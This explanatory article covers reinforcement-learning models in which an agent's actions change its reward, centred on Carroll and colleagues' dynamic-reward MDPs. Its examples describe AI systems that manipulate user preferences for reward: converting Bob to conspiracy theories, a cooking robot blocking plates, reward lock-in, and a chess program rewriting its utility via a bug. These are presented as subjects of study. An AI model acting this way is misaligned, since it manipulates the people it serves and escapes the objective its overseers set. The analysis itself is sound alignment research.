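# Decision problems in which an agent's actions change its reward

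## In what ways can an agent's actions change its reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a numerical score. Textbooks usually treat the rule that produces the score as fixed before the agent starts and beyond its control. This assumption suits chess better than it suits a video recommender or a chatbot, where the score comes from a person, because a system that deals with the same person every day can change what that person likes. Over the past decade, researchers have built several formal models of decision problems with this kind of feedback. The models differ in what the agent's actions change, but they are easy to confuse because the phrase "the agent changes its reward" describes all of them.

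### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the other models modify. An invented example has all the parts of an MDP. Mira opens a video app once every evening, and the app recommends one video.

The *state* records whatever about the situation matters for what happens next. Here, Mira either has not started a drama series or is following it. The app has two *actions*, showing a short clip or showing the next episode of the series. The *transition function* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. In this example the transitions are deterministic. After an episode, Mira is following the series, and a clip leaves the state unchanged. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. Suppose a clip is worth 2 to Mira in either state, a first episode 1 because she doesn't yet know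 the characters, and any later episode 4.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps that count. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected *cumulative reward*, the sum of R over all H steps. Over three evenings, clips alone earn 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and episodes alone earn 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so the best policy earns less on the first evening. If only tonight counts, the clip is better because it earns 2 and the episode earns 1. Where a problem has no natural last step, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. Discounting can reverse the ranking. With γ = 0.25, three evenings of clips earn 2.625 and three evenings of episodes earn 2.25.

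"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If Mira tired of the series after ten episodes, two values would not be enough, and the state would have to include the number of episodes she had watched.

The reward function in this example is a short table of numbers, and calling it fixed means two things. First, the same table applies to every evening and every policy, so the totals 9 and 6 can be compared on a single scale and "best policy" has a definite meaning. Second, the agent cannot change the table. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same physical body, because "it defines the task facing the agent". The agent may still know the whole table, since the boundary between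 agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent fully controls, not of what it knows.

A recommender can change its reward by changing its user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally take engagement, such as clicks, as the reward. Whether a user clicks depends on her preferences at the time, so if those preferences change, the same recommendation can earn a different reward.

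### Changing a state, a preference, an estimate or a training environment

When the app shows Mira a first episode on Monday so that Tuesday's episode gives a reward of 4, its action raises its later reward. The reward table is the same on both days, but the app has moved Mira to a row with a higher reward. Planning in an MDP consists largely of such moves, as when a robot recharges its battery before a long search for empty cans.

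The app could also have a third action, a political panel show on which the guests shout at each other. At first Mira finds it unpleasant, and its reward is −3 whichever state she is in. But one evening of watching it gives her a new reward table, in which the show is worth 5 and everything else is worth 0. This time the app has changed how she evaluates outcomes. Researchers write θ, the *reward parameter*, for whatever in a person currently determines those evaluations, and each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. Mira at each value of θ is a different *temporal self*. Carroll and colleagues model the situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which θ can change over time and the agent's actions can affect how it changes.

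"Following the series" is part of the state and "likes the shouting show" is a preference, although both are facts about Mira's mind. We can tell them apart by holding one step fixed (the same starting state, action and next state) and asking whether Mira would give it a different reward at different times. Before she starts the series, she can already agree that a third episode will be worth 4 to someone who is following it, so one reward table applies whether or not she is following it. But she would give the same evening with the shouting show different rewards at different times.

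A person who has just eaten breakfast does not want an assistant to serve breakfast, but Carroll and colleagues think it debatable whether this is a change of reward. They are inclined to say that satiation and changed beliefs generally should not count. Their formalism leaves the question open, partly because methods that learn rewards from human behaviour do not cleanly separate preferences from moods, beliefs and biases. A change in any factor that a method fails to separate out will appear in its output as a changed reward function. So θ covers more than preferences in the everyday sense, and where the modeller draws the line between θ and the ordinary state is partly a choice.

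The agent's actions can also change what it believes about Mira without changing Mira. Suppose the app does not know her table and gives even odds to her enjoying series or being bored by them. It recommends an episode, and she switches it off after five minutes. The app now considers it more likely that series bore her. If it had recommended only clips, the odds might have stayed even indefinitely. The agent's actions affect its estimate of the reward function by determining which evidence it gets.

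The usual model here is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines as a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The reward parameter θ is static and only the human knows it, but both players know the prior probabilities of its possible values. The robot has to act well without observing everything that affects the payoff, a condition known as partial observability. Because the real θ determines both players' payoffs, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the objective doesn't need to include teaching or learning as explicit aims.

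That argument depends on rewarding the robot according to the real θ. Suppose designers instead rewarded the app according to its own current estimate of Mira's taste. The app could then gain reward by asking a leading question, or by using tests that she was bound to "pass", because a convenient conclusion would earn as much reward as a correct one. Such a learning process is *riggable*, meaning that its expected conclusion depends on the agent's policy.

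*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier studies of assistance games as using small grid worlds, with around ten or fewer possible values of θ and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Its own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the game as a repeated interaction in which the human's private preferences are a state indexed by round. It scores the human and assistant together by a form of regret, which measures how far they fall short of a benchmark set by the best joint policy in hindsight.

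The feedback loop can also include the company that operates the app. In January the company trains a policy on its viewing records, and in February it deploys the policy, which recommends series heavily. Some people who only wanted clips cancel their accounts, and those who stay begin to use the app differently. In March the company retrains on February's records, which come from an audience that February's policy helped shape. This can happen without anyone trying to influence a particular viewer's preferences.

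In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) study MDPs whose reward and transition functions may both depend on the policy the learner deploys. They write M(π) for the MDP that results from deploying policy π. The states, actions, discount factor and starting-state distribution are the same for every π. Their motivating examples include recommender systems that change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. The idea comes from performative prediction, the study of classifiers whose predictions change the data they are later applied to.

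This model differs from a DR-MDP in two ways. First, the change is a response to the policy as a whole, whereas in a DR-MDP it happens step by step as θ moves. Second, Mandal and colleagues do not explain why the environment responds, because they do not treat the audience as an agent with its own aims. The learner's data are also limited, because it sees the new environment only through the policy it has just deployed. In March, the company therefore has many records of how its new audience reacts to series but few of how that audience reacts to clips.

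In the limiting case, the agent edits its own objective with no person involved. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats each action as both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function here plays the part of the reward function and scores the agent's history of actions and observations. The paper describes a chess program that sends its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it send a particular string to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's power by letting it make any such edit at any time. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the task is now inside the boundary of the agent's control.

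| What the agent's actions change | Formal model | What stays fixed | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Markov decision process | The reward function and the transition function | The state and the reward |
| The person's evaluations | Dynamic-reward MDP | The set of possible reward functions and the rules by which θ moves | The state and the current θ |
| The agent's estimate of those evaluations | Assistance game, in its basic form | The person's θ | The state and the person's behaviour, but not θ |
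| The environment that supplies later training data | Performative reinforcement learning | States, actions, discount factor, starting distribution, and the way the environment responds to a policy | Records gathered under the policy now in use |
| The agent's own objective | Utility self-modification | The way the outside world responds to actions, which the edits do not affect | Its past actions and what it perceived after each |

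The table describes idealised models. Carroll and colleagues, for instance, assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could come to have and how the person moves between them, though they acknowledge that in practice someone would have to learn this from data. A real recommender probably does several of the things in the table at once, and its records may not be enough to tell them apart. If Mira watches more of the shouting show in March than in January, she may have got caught up in a running story, come to like shouting, or liked it all along while the app was slow to detect it. Figures for the whole audience could also change because viewers with habits like Mira's in January have left.

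### Which reward function should judge the policy?

Which reward function should be used to judge a policy that helps decide which one exists? The question does not arise in an ordinary MDP, which has only one reward function. In Mira's case, a policy that recommends the shouting show on all three evenings earns −9 by the table she starts with and 15 by the table she ends with. It earns −3 + 5 + 5 = 7 if each evening is scored by the table she holds that evening. The series policy earns 9 by her first table and 0 by her later one. The two tables rank the policies in opposite orders, and the app's own choice determines whether Mira ever comes to hold the second table.

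The same question arises in the other models. A company that retrains on its own records can score a policy in the environment that produced the records or in the one the policy will create. A self-modifying agent can score an edit by its current utility function or by the one the edit installs. The question does not arise in the basic assistance game, because the person's θ does not change, but it does once an estimate that the agent can influence replaces θ as the standard for scoring.

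Putting θ into the state makes the process formally an ordinary MDP, but it doesn't settle which reward function to use. "Mira who likes shouting" becomes one more situation she can be in, and a single larger reward function covers these richer states. Carroll and colleagues reply that this function still needs numbers in it, and that the two selves disagree about what the numbers should be. The most natural choice scores each step by the θ held at that step, which gives the total of 7, but this adopts one answer to the question without arguing for it. Other answers fit into an MDP equally well, provided the state carries enough of the history. Whoever sets up the problem still has to choose between −9, 15, 7 and any other way of counting before there is a best policy to look for.

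## What is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process?

Carroll and colleagues designed the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) to fully describe cases like Mira's without deciding which of her selves over time should judge the app.

### The definition

Formally, a DR-MDP is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions, as in an MDP, and Θ is the set of values that θ can take. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s, when the person is at θ, leads to state s′ and θ′. Because a single function covers both changes, the state and what the person wants can each affect how the other changes. R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

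Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is at a different θ. If Mira later comes to love the shouting show, the model includes both today's Mira's rating of an evening spent watching it then and her future self's rating of the same evening.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function R_θ operationally, as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if someone used it today to learn how the person evaluates every possible step. Running the same method on the same person 80 years later would almost certainly give a different output. They accept that each of us might have one true reward function underneath, but they doubt that anyone could find it, because that would take either a correct mathematical model of every human bias or a person in an ideally informed and unbiased frame of mind.

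Rewards learned in this way can pick up noise as well as moods and beliefs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies human feedback on moral questions that changes over time. Some of the change may reflect people working out what they think, and some may be random variation. The paper suggests reweighting the feedback where the change is legitimate and using noise-robust optimisation where people's answers fluctuate randomly. In a DR-MDP built from learned rewards, both kinds of change would appear as movement in θ.

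### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. There is only one state, and Bob starts at θ_natural. At each step the system either shows him the theories, which puts him at θ_influenced, or does nothing, which puts him at θ_natural. His natural and influenced selves score the system's actions as follows.

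| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob assigns −100 to showing the material even when Bob already believes it. Influenced Bob wants the system to keep showing it even if he stops believing it.

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all H steps, with the same θ judging throughout:

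E_π[ R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Over three steps, always doing nothing earns a total of 30 under natural Bob's reward function and −300 under influenced Bob's. For always showing the material, the totals are −300 and 300. Each policy is the best possible for one self and the worst possible for the other. Bob's DR-MDP is therefore *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ.

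Two selves can assign different rewards to every action without creating this ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, one self gives doing nothing a reward of 5 and acting a reward of 0, while the other gives them 25 and 20. Both prefer doing nothing, so never acting is optimal for both. Changing a single reward can also remove the ambiguity. If influenced Bob gave 150 to doing nothing, he would be a conspiracy theorist who still preferred the system to do nothing, and his two selves would agree on the best policy.

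The example therefore depends on its numbers. The authors acknowledge this but defend the numbers as plausible answers from someone in Bob's position. A man who despises conspiracy theorists might object to the material most strongly when he imagines having become one.

### Choosing a utility over whole trajectories

Finding a best policy in an ambiguous DR-MDP requires choosing how to combine the selves' evaluations. Carroll and colleagues express this choice as a utility function U(ξ), which assigns a single score to each trajectory ξ. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every state, θ and action in order. A policy is optimal with respect to U if it has the highest expected U.

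U can add up the rewards given by the θ held at each step (real-time reward), by the θ held at the start (initial reward) or by the θ held at the end (final reward). It can also use a θ that Bob never holds during the run, or count the steps he spends as his natural self instead of adding up rewards. Each choice turns the same DR-MDP into a different optimisation problem, so whether converting Bob counts as a success depends on U.

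### Why not put θ in the state?

An objector could still make θ part of the state, as with Mira, and have the enlarged MDP's single reward function score each step by the θ the person holds at that step. Showing a conspiracy theory to converted Bob would then earn 100. This scoring amounts to real-time reward, and it ignores the θ that the person will hold just after the step. Carroll and colleagues point out that the enlarged MDP provides no reason to count that later θ less than the current one.

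They give an example in which this way of filling in the numbers favors a policy that neither self would choose. It uses the self who scores doing nothing at 5 and acting at 0, and the self who scores them at 25 and 20. Acting moves the person to the self with the larger numbers, and doing nothing moves them to the self with the smaller numbers. Suppose the person starts with the smaller numbers and the run lasts three steps. Doing nothing throughout earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 in real-time reward. Acting twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, the highest possible total. But both selves would rather the system did nothing throughout. The self with the smaller numbers scores that policy at 15 and the 45-point policy at 5, and the self with the larger numbers scores them at 75 and 65.

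A defender of real-time reward could argue that the self with the larger rewards is happier, so the system benefits the person by keeping them in that state. This position is coherent, but it assumes that 25 from one self and 5 from another are on the same scale, and it has the system act on that comparison against the stated wishes of both selves. Carroll and colleagues consider this view and reject it because they think the system should respect a judgement on which the person's selves agree.

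The objector can instead leave the entries in the enlarged reward function unspecified. Then the enlarged MDP and the DR-MDP have the same content, and somebody still has to choose U. The argument for the DR-MDP is then about notation. It keeps each self's evaluation of each step visible, so a designer can compare ways of combining these evaluations.

Economists had a similar argument decades ago. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker maintained that economists should treat tastes as fixed and explain changes in behaviour by changes in people's circumstances. Carroll and colleagues accept that this keeps a model simpler, but argue that it causes serious problems when an AI system is doing the optimising, because under standard objectives it will often be optimal for the system to influence people's preferences in ways the model ignores.

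### The reduction theorem

The objector is right in a precise sense. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any choice of U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies.

The proof builds this MDP directly. Its state at each step is the entire history so far, including every earlier state, θ and action. Each transition appends the newest action and its result to that history. The reward is zero until the run ends, and the final reward is U(ξ) for the completed history. The total reward of any run therefore equals its utility. A given policy also produces each run with the same probability in both processes, so it has the same expected score in both, and the best policies coincide. (The policies have to be free to depend on the history too, since a U that takes the past into account may call for actions that do the same.)

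Adding the full history to the state makes the state space much larger. Bob's system has two possible actions per step, so after 30 steps there are 2³⁰ possible histories, more than a billion. Some objectives need far less; for real-time reward, adding the current θ to the state is enough. The authors leave open which other objectives allow such a shortcut.

The theorem takes U as given, so it provides no reason to prefer one choice of U over another. If one engineer scores every run by natural Bob's table and another uses influenced Bob's, the construction gives each of them a correct MDP. The system should always do nothing in the first MDP and always show conspiracy theories in the second.

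### Same mathematics, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that no rule could work out the right U from the DR-MDP alone, even by looking at how the selves are connected and how strongly each one feels. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the nudges to continue even on days when she is tired and won't welcome them.

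These are Bob's numbers with different labels, and the transitions match as well. (The paper in fact prints the numbers for Diana and describes the two examples as mathematically identical.) But many people will feel that the system should leave Bob alone, and at least some will feel that energised Diana is the better judge of whether she should exercise.

If both of these reactions are correct, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right. The structure is the same in both cases, so such a rule must return the same policy, apart from the labels. A rule that keeps Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist therefore also leaves Diana on the couch.

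Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single process that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. Their claim that any choice of U must then go wrong in one of the two is too strong as worded, because U takes the whole trajectory as its input, including the state. A designer could therefore write one rule for Bob's state and another for Diana's. The argument does rule out general formulas that treat the two situations alike, such as "add up the rewards given by the initial self". They accept that a custom objective is easy to write for a toy example, but they are concerned with systems such as social media feeds, which can push people towards or away from hobbies, travel plans and political parties, and for which nobody could write a separate rule for every kind of influence.

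The assumption about the verdicts is also open to question. In its own examples, the paper grades doing nothing as roughly acceptable for Diana and nudging her as hard to assess, and it raises the concern that the nudge might be paternalistic. By those grades, a rule that always does nothing does tolerably well in both cases. The argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and firmly opposed verdicts, but Bob and Diana may not be that pair. A better case to pair with Bob's might be a patient who refuses treatment during a depressive episode and is grateful for it after recovering, provided the learned numbers were the same.

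A sceptic can reply that we react differently to Bob and Diana because we know things about conspiracy theories and exercise that the tables leave out. If those facts matter, they belong in the model, and once they are added, the two cases no longer have the same structure.

Carroll and colleagues answer mainly on practical grounds. They think it would be very hard to elicit everything morally relevant, especially as rewards, and quite plausible that a learning method would return the same or very similar numbers for both cases. They add that even the true reward functions might be the same if there is no common scale for comparing different selves or different people. Without such a scale, we can't compare Diana's hundred with Bob's hundred to work out who minds more.

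The sceptic is right about what a richer model could contain. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose one in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on the DR-MDP. Their model tracks the person's beliefs about the world as well as the state of the world and θ, and it separates what the system does from the way its designers have it present information and ask for input. It could distinguish Bob, whose new preferences rest on false beliefs, from Diana, whose new preferences do not. This would give a designer better grounds for choosing U, but the designer would still have to decide that preferences resting on false beliefs carry less authority, and write that decision into the objective. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that if beliefs were modelled separately, a designer would want a U that the system cannot raise by deceiving the user, and that choosing one is a normative step. *Moral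 Change or Noise?* makes a related argument about human feedback, that developers need to understand how a preference changed before they can decide how to treat the change.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whichever U a designer picks, it is useful to know whether it encourages the system to change people. That requires defining influence relative to a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the *inaction policy*, π_noop, which takes a "do nothing" action at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of θ that results from this policy. A policy *influences* the person's reward if it produces any other distribution. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person's reward.

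For Bob, the natural evolution is to stay at θ_natural for the whole run with probability 1, so showing him a single conspiracy theory is already influence. (As printed, the definition ends the sequence of θ just before the last action takes effect. Their one-step examples count that effect too, so it makes sense to include it.)

People also change when no system intervenes, and the definition allows for that. If a teenager would have outgrown a taste for shouting shows but an app keeps it alive, the teenager has been influenced as much as Mira has. Inaction by construction leaves the natural evolution unchanged, but that evolution may involve a good deal of change. Kanwal and Tran miss this when they write that "inaction leaves reward unchanged by construction".

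The definition includes beneficial influence. Diana's trainer influences her, as does any successful tutor or therapist. It also includes unintended influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that earns reward only for behaving as randomly as possible. Such a system acts without regard to its effect on anyone, but if random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, its objective still counts as creating an influence incentive. Definitions based on the causal structure of the training set-up would class the same shift as an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

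The word "every" makes the definition of an incentive demanding. If an objective gives all runs the same score, every policy is optimal, including doing nothing, so there is no influence incentive. But training could still produce a policy that converts Bob, since that policy scores equally well. An objective without an influence incentive therefore allows a system to leave people alone but does not always make it do so.

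Influence is also a property of the distribution over runs, so a utility U that scores one run at a time cannot fully capture it. Suppose that Bob, left to himself, has an even chance of drifting into conspiracy theories. A policy that is certain to convert him changes the odds, but the run it produces could have happened anyway, and U gives that run the same score either way. To forbid the change in the odds, a designer must constrain the policy itself, in addition to choosing U.

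All of this depends on being able to define inaction. For Mira's app, inaction could mean a blank screen, a list of videos in upload order, or last year's recommender, and the same policy may count as influence when compared with one of these but not another. In an example about a system that can serve either news or clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat serving news as inaction, reasoning that a site ranking posts by upvotes would do that by default. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary, and they advise designers to be even more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

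### What the model takes for granted

The inaction policy is one of four assumptions that Carroll and colleagues state explicitly. Another is that the designer already knows every reward function and how θ moves between them. They sketch how someone might learn this by grouping people who share the same θ, learning one reward function per group, and estimating how θ changes from records of many people over time. This works only if θ is observable, people with the same θ change in the same way, and the records cover all the cases that matter. None of these conditions is safe to assume for real users. But Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming the designer has this knowledge strengthens their negative conclusions, because choosing U remains hard even then.

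They also suggest that θ could represent the aggregated preferences of a group. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) addresses the concern at the scale of a society and cites DR-MDPs as a way to model preference change and AI influence. It criticises alignment methods that aim at a fixed set of values or at a user's currently inferred preferences, and warns that a system which holds people to their past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as society changes. The inaction baseline would be even harder to determine for a whole society.

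Every θ in Θ is also assumed to be *reachable*, meaning that at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. This excludes selves that people aspire to but can never become, such as the perfectly informed and impartial observer to whom some philosophers appeal. If Bob's two selves agreed on a best policy but his ideal self did not, including the ideal self would make an unambiguous process ambiguous.

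The last assumption is that R_θ depends only on a state, an action and the next state, not on the next θ. Natural Bob can therefore object to the system showing him conspiracy theories, but he cannot object separately to becoming a person who believes them. If Bob would enjoy the videos and dreaded only how they would change him, the model could not distinguish his dread from a dislike of the videos unless the state included some information about θ. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

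Kanwal and Tran instead turn such *meta-preferences* into limits on the system, and they do not assume that θ is observable. Their system estimates the person's well-being over the whole run and chooses the policy that maximises this estimate within those limits. One limit is on the conflict that builds up between layers of the person's preferences, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. Another is on how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back with the θ they hold at the end.

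If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, he ends as influenced Bob, who gives each step his top score of 100 and would change nothing. If the system always does nothing, he ends as natural Bob, who is just as content. Both policies satisfy the retrospective limit because neither leaves Bob dissatisfied. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in values to be "epistemically grounded" and "bounded against manipulation", so Bob's protection depends on those conditions and on whoever decides what counts as manipulation.

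## Should a person's past, present or future preferences judge the outcome?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that an assistant cannot always satisfy both a person's earlier and later preferences. The designer has to decide which of Alice's preferences count, and in a DR-MDP does this by choosing the utility function U that scores whole trajectories.

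The four simplest choices all add up one reward per step. They differ in whose reward function supplies the number.

| Objective | Score for a run | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | The person living through a moment should be the one who judges it |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | People refine their wants over time, so they judge best in hindsight |
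| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | If later changes in θ earn nothing, the agent should have no reason to cause them |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ\*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | One self, θ\*, is the right judge for this situation |

Each sum runs from t = 0 to t = H − 1, and the agent maximises its expected value. θ_H is the person's θ after the last action takes effect.

Under initial reward, Alice's assistant refuses to order the fast food. Under real-time or final reward, the best policy may be to place the order and also soothe her worries about her health, if that makes her easier to satisfy.

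### Real-time reward

Natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100, while converted Bob scores each further theory at 100. If the system always shows him theories, natural Bob judges the first and converted Bob judges the rest, so the system earns −100 + 100(H − 1) over H steps. It earns 10H by doing nothing.

With a horizon of two steps, influencing Bob yields a total reward of 0, compared with 20 for not influencing him. With three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and with ten steps they are 800 and 100. Natural Bob's objection counts only as a one-time penalty, which the system can offset with the influenced Bob's later approval.

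Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup. Each soup needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also gets θ points for every onion they deliver and 1 − θ for every plate, so a higher θ means a stronger preference for delivering onions. Doing a job makes them like it more, because each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate halves it. Someone who cares only about plates can get one extra point per soup, while someone who cares only about onions can get three. The robot can therefore raise real-time reward by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions.

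Both examples add one self's numbers to another's, which needs justification. In the earlier case, one self scores inaction at 5 and action at 0, and the other scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, yet over three steps real-time reward favours a path worth 45 over inaction worth 15. Subtracting 20 from both of the second self's numbers leaves its ranking of every three-step policy unchanged. But the path is then worth only 5, so real-time reward favours inaction, which is still worth 15. The original verdict therefore depended on the second self's numbers really being 20 points higher.

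Someone who equates reward with happiness can insist that those 20 points are real, but must then accept that the system ought to convert Bob if his numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute both the common scale and the assumption that a life's value is the sum of its moments' values. They use additive scoring for all the objectives they compare, but try to stay neutral about the common scale.

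They also doubt that learned rewards are accurate enough to support such comparisons. One reason for doubt is that most reward learning relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts a person's choice between two options from the difference between their scores. Adding 20 to both scores doesn't change the difference, so the prediction stays the same. We can therefore learn from such data that each self prefers inaction by 5 points, but not that one self is better off than the other by 20.

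Another defence of real-time reward is that Bob's numbers are wrong. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first theory far below −100, and lower still when more time remains. Over 30 steps, his score would have to fall below −2,600 for inaction to earn more total reward.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this would let natural Bob choose his scores after seeing converted Bob's. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores until conversion came out ahead again, and the adjustments would never end. They compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to swing a result. Natural Bob has already objected to the later steps, since his table gives each of them −100. Real-time reward leaves those entries out of the sum because he is by then no longer the self whose scores count.

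### Final reward

The case for final reward is that people often understand an experience only once it is over. A student who resented a strict teacher may be grateful at graduation, and it seems reasonable for the graduate's opinion to count.

Under final reward, converting Bob is optimal even when the run lasts a single step. He ends the step converted and scores it at 100 if the system shows him one conspiracy theory, but ends as natural Bob and scores it at 10 if the system does nothing. Over H steps the totals are 100H and 10H. Real-time reward made conversion suboptimal in very short runs, because natural Bob judged the first step. Final reward doesn't count his objection, and Carroll and colleagues call it a "carte blanche" for influence.

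The argument from hindsight depends on the later self knowing more than the earlier one, which may be true of the graduate. But Bob's later self differs only because the system showed him conspiracy theories, and the objective gives his later judgment the same weight however he came to hold it.

Final reward also needs a common scale, even though only one self judges each run, because the system compares runs judged by different selves. At a horizon of one step, it compares 100 on converted Bob's scale with 10 on natural Bob's. Multiplying natural Bob's rewards by 20 would change none of his preferences, but inaction would then win by 200 to 100.

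### Initial reward and lock-in

Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from a later self's approval. If Bob starts as his natural self, the best policy is to do nothing, as most people would hope. The initial self scores every run, so nobody has to compare different selves.

If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. Left alone, he would return to his natural self, but the system keeps him at his current θ. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of an entire society, and apply it to one person interacting with one system. If a chance event turned Bob back into his natural self halfway through, he would hate the material, but the system would still show it to him and convert him again.

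Learning a new reward function from time to time may not free Bob from the system's influence. If the company asks him every month what he wants, he may well tell it to carry on, because its own system has kept him converted.

In the cooking game, the robot now interferes in the opposite direction. A person who starts out caring only about plates might pick up an onion because it would help the score. Delivering it would make them care about onions and draw them away from the plates they originally cared about, so the robot has a reason to block them. A therapy chatbot could do something similar with more serious results. If its developer learned a reward model from a user who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns after the user would have begun to question them.

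People sometimes want lock-in, and Alice asked for it explicitly. A system that dropped her instruction the moment she felt hungry would be no use to her. But initial reward doesn't distinguish her deliberate commitment from the opinions Bob happened to hold on the day the system was switched on. It judges outcomes entirely by whichever preferences came first.

### The Writer's Curse

Optimizing a person's initial reward can also turn them into someone who no longer shares the preferences it represents. Carroll and colleagues give an example called the Writer's Curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

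While Derek has the ambition to be a poet, he scores a life of poetry highly, so under initial reward the assistant should encourage him to write and never stop. This makes him hate being a poet and score his life at −10 a step, but the assistant keeps him there because its objective still uses his original preferences. Replacing −10 with −10,000 would not change the best policy, since the scores he gives after he changes don't count. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that a policy with the highest possible initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward.

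Another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, illustrates the mechanism with numbers. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores each day at −1. The assistant can get him to drink two only by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his original preferences, that day would score 0, which is perfect. But the anxious Charlie wants three units, and he scores the same day at −5, partly from disappointment and partly from worry.

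Ignoring changes in θ removes the incentive to cause them only when the outcomes that the initial self prefers are available without changing him. Bob's natural self can get what he wants without changing, but Derek's ambitious self can't.

Under real-time reward, which gave such a bad result for Bob, the best policy is to leave Derek alone. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. This makes sense if his ambition returns once he stops being a poet, because the Derek who judges the outcome is then the one who wanted the poems, and he approves of a period he disliked while living through it.

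Carroll and colleagues grade the initial-reward policy as undesirable for Derek, while allowing that readers may disagree. There is some room for disagreement, since Derek originally wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and his unhappiness alone doesn't show that he was mistaken. But it is hard to defend an assistant that keeps a miserable man at his desk indefinitely because of something he once wanted, particularly as he now wants to leave.

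### Privileged reward

If neither a person's initial nor final preferences are reliable, a designer can choose which preferences to judge the outcome by. Privileged reward uses one chosen set of preferences, θ\*, throughout. Initial reward is the special case in which θ\* is the person's initial preferences.

The preferences used to judge the outcome may belong to a self the person never becomes. Carroll and colleagues put two earlier proposals in this category. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) try to infer what a person would choose without certain biases. Either approach might help Bob, provided a better-informed Bob would reject the conspiracy theories.

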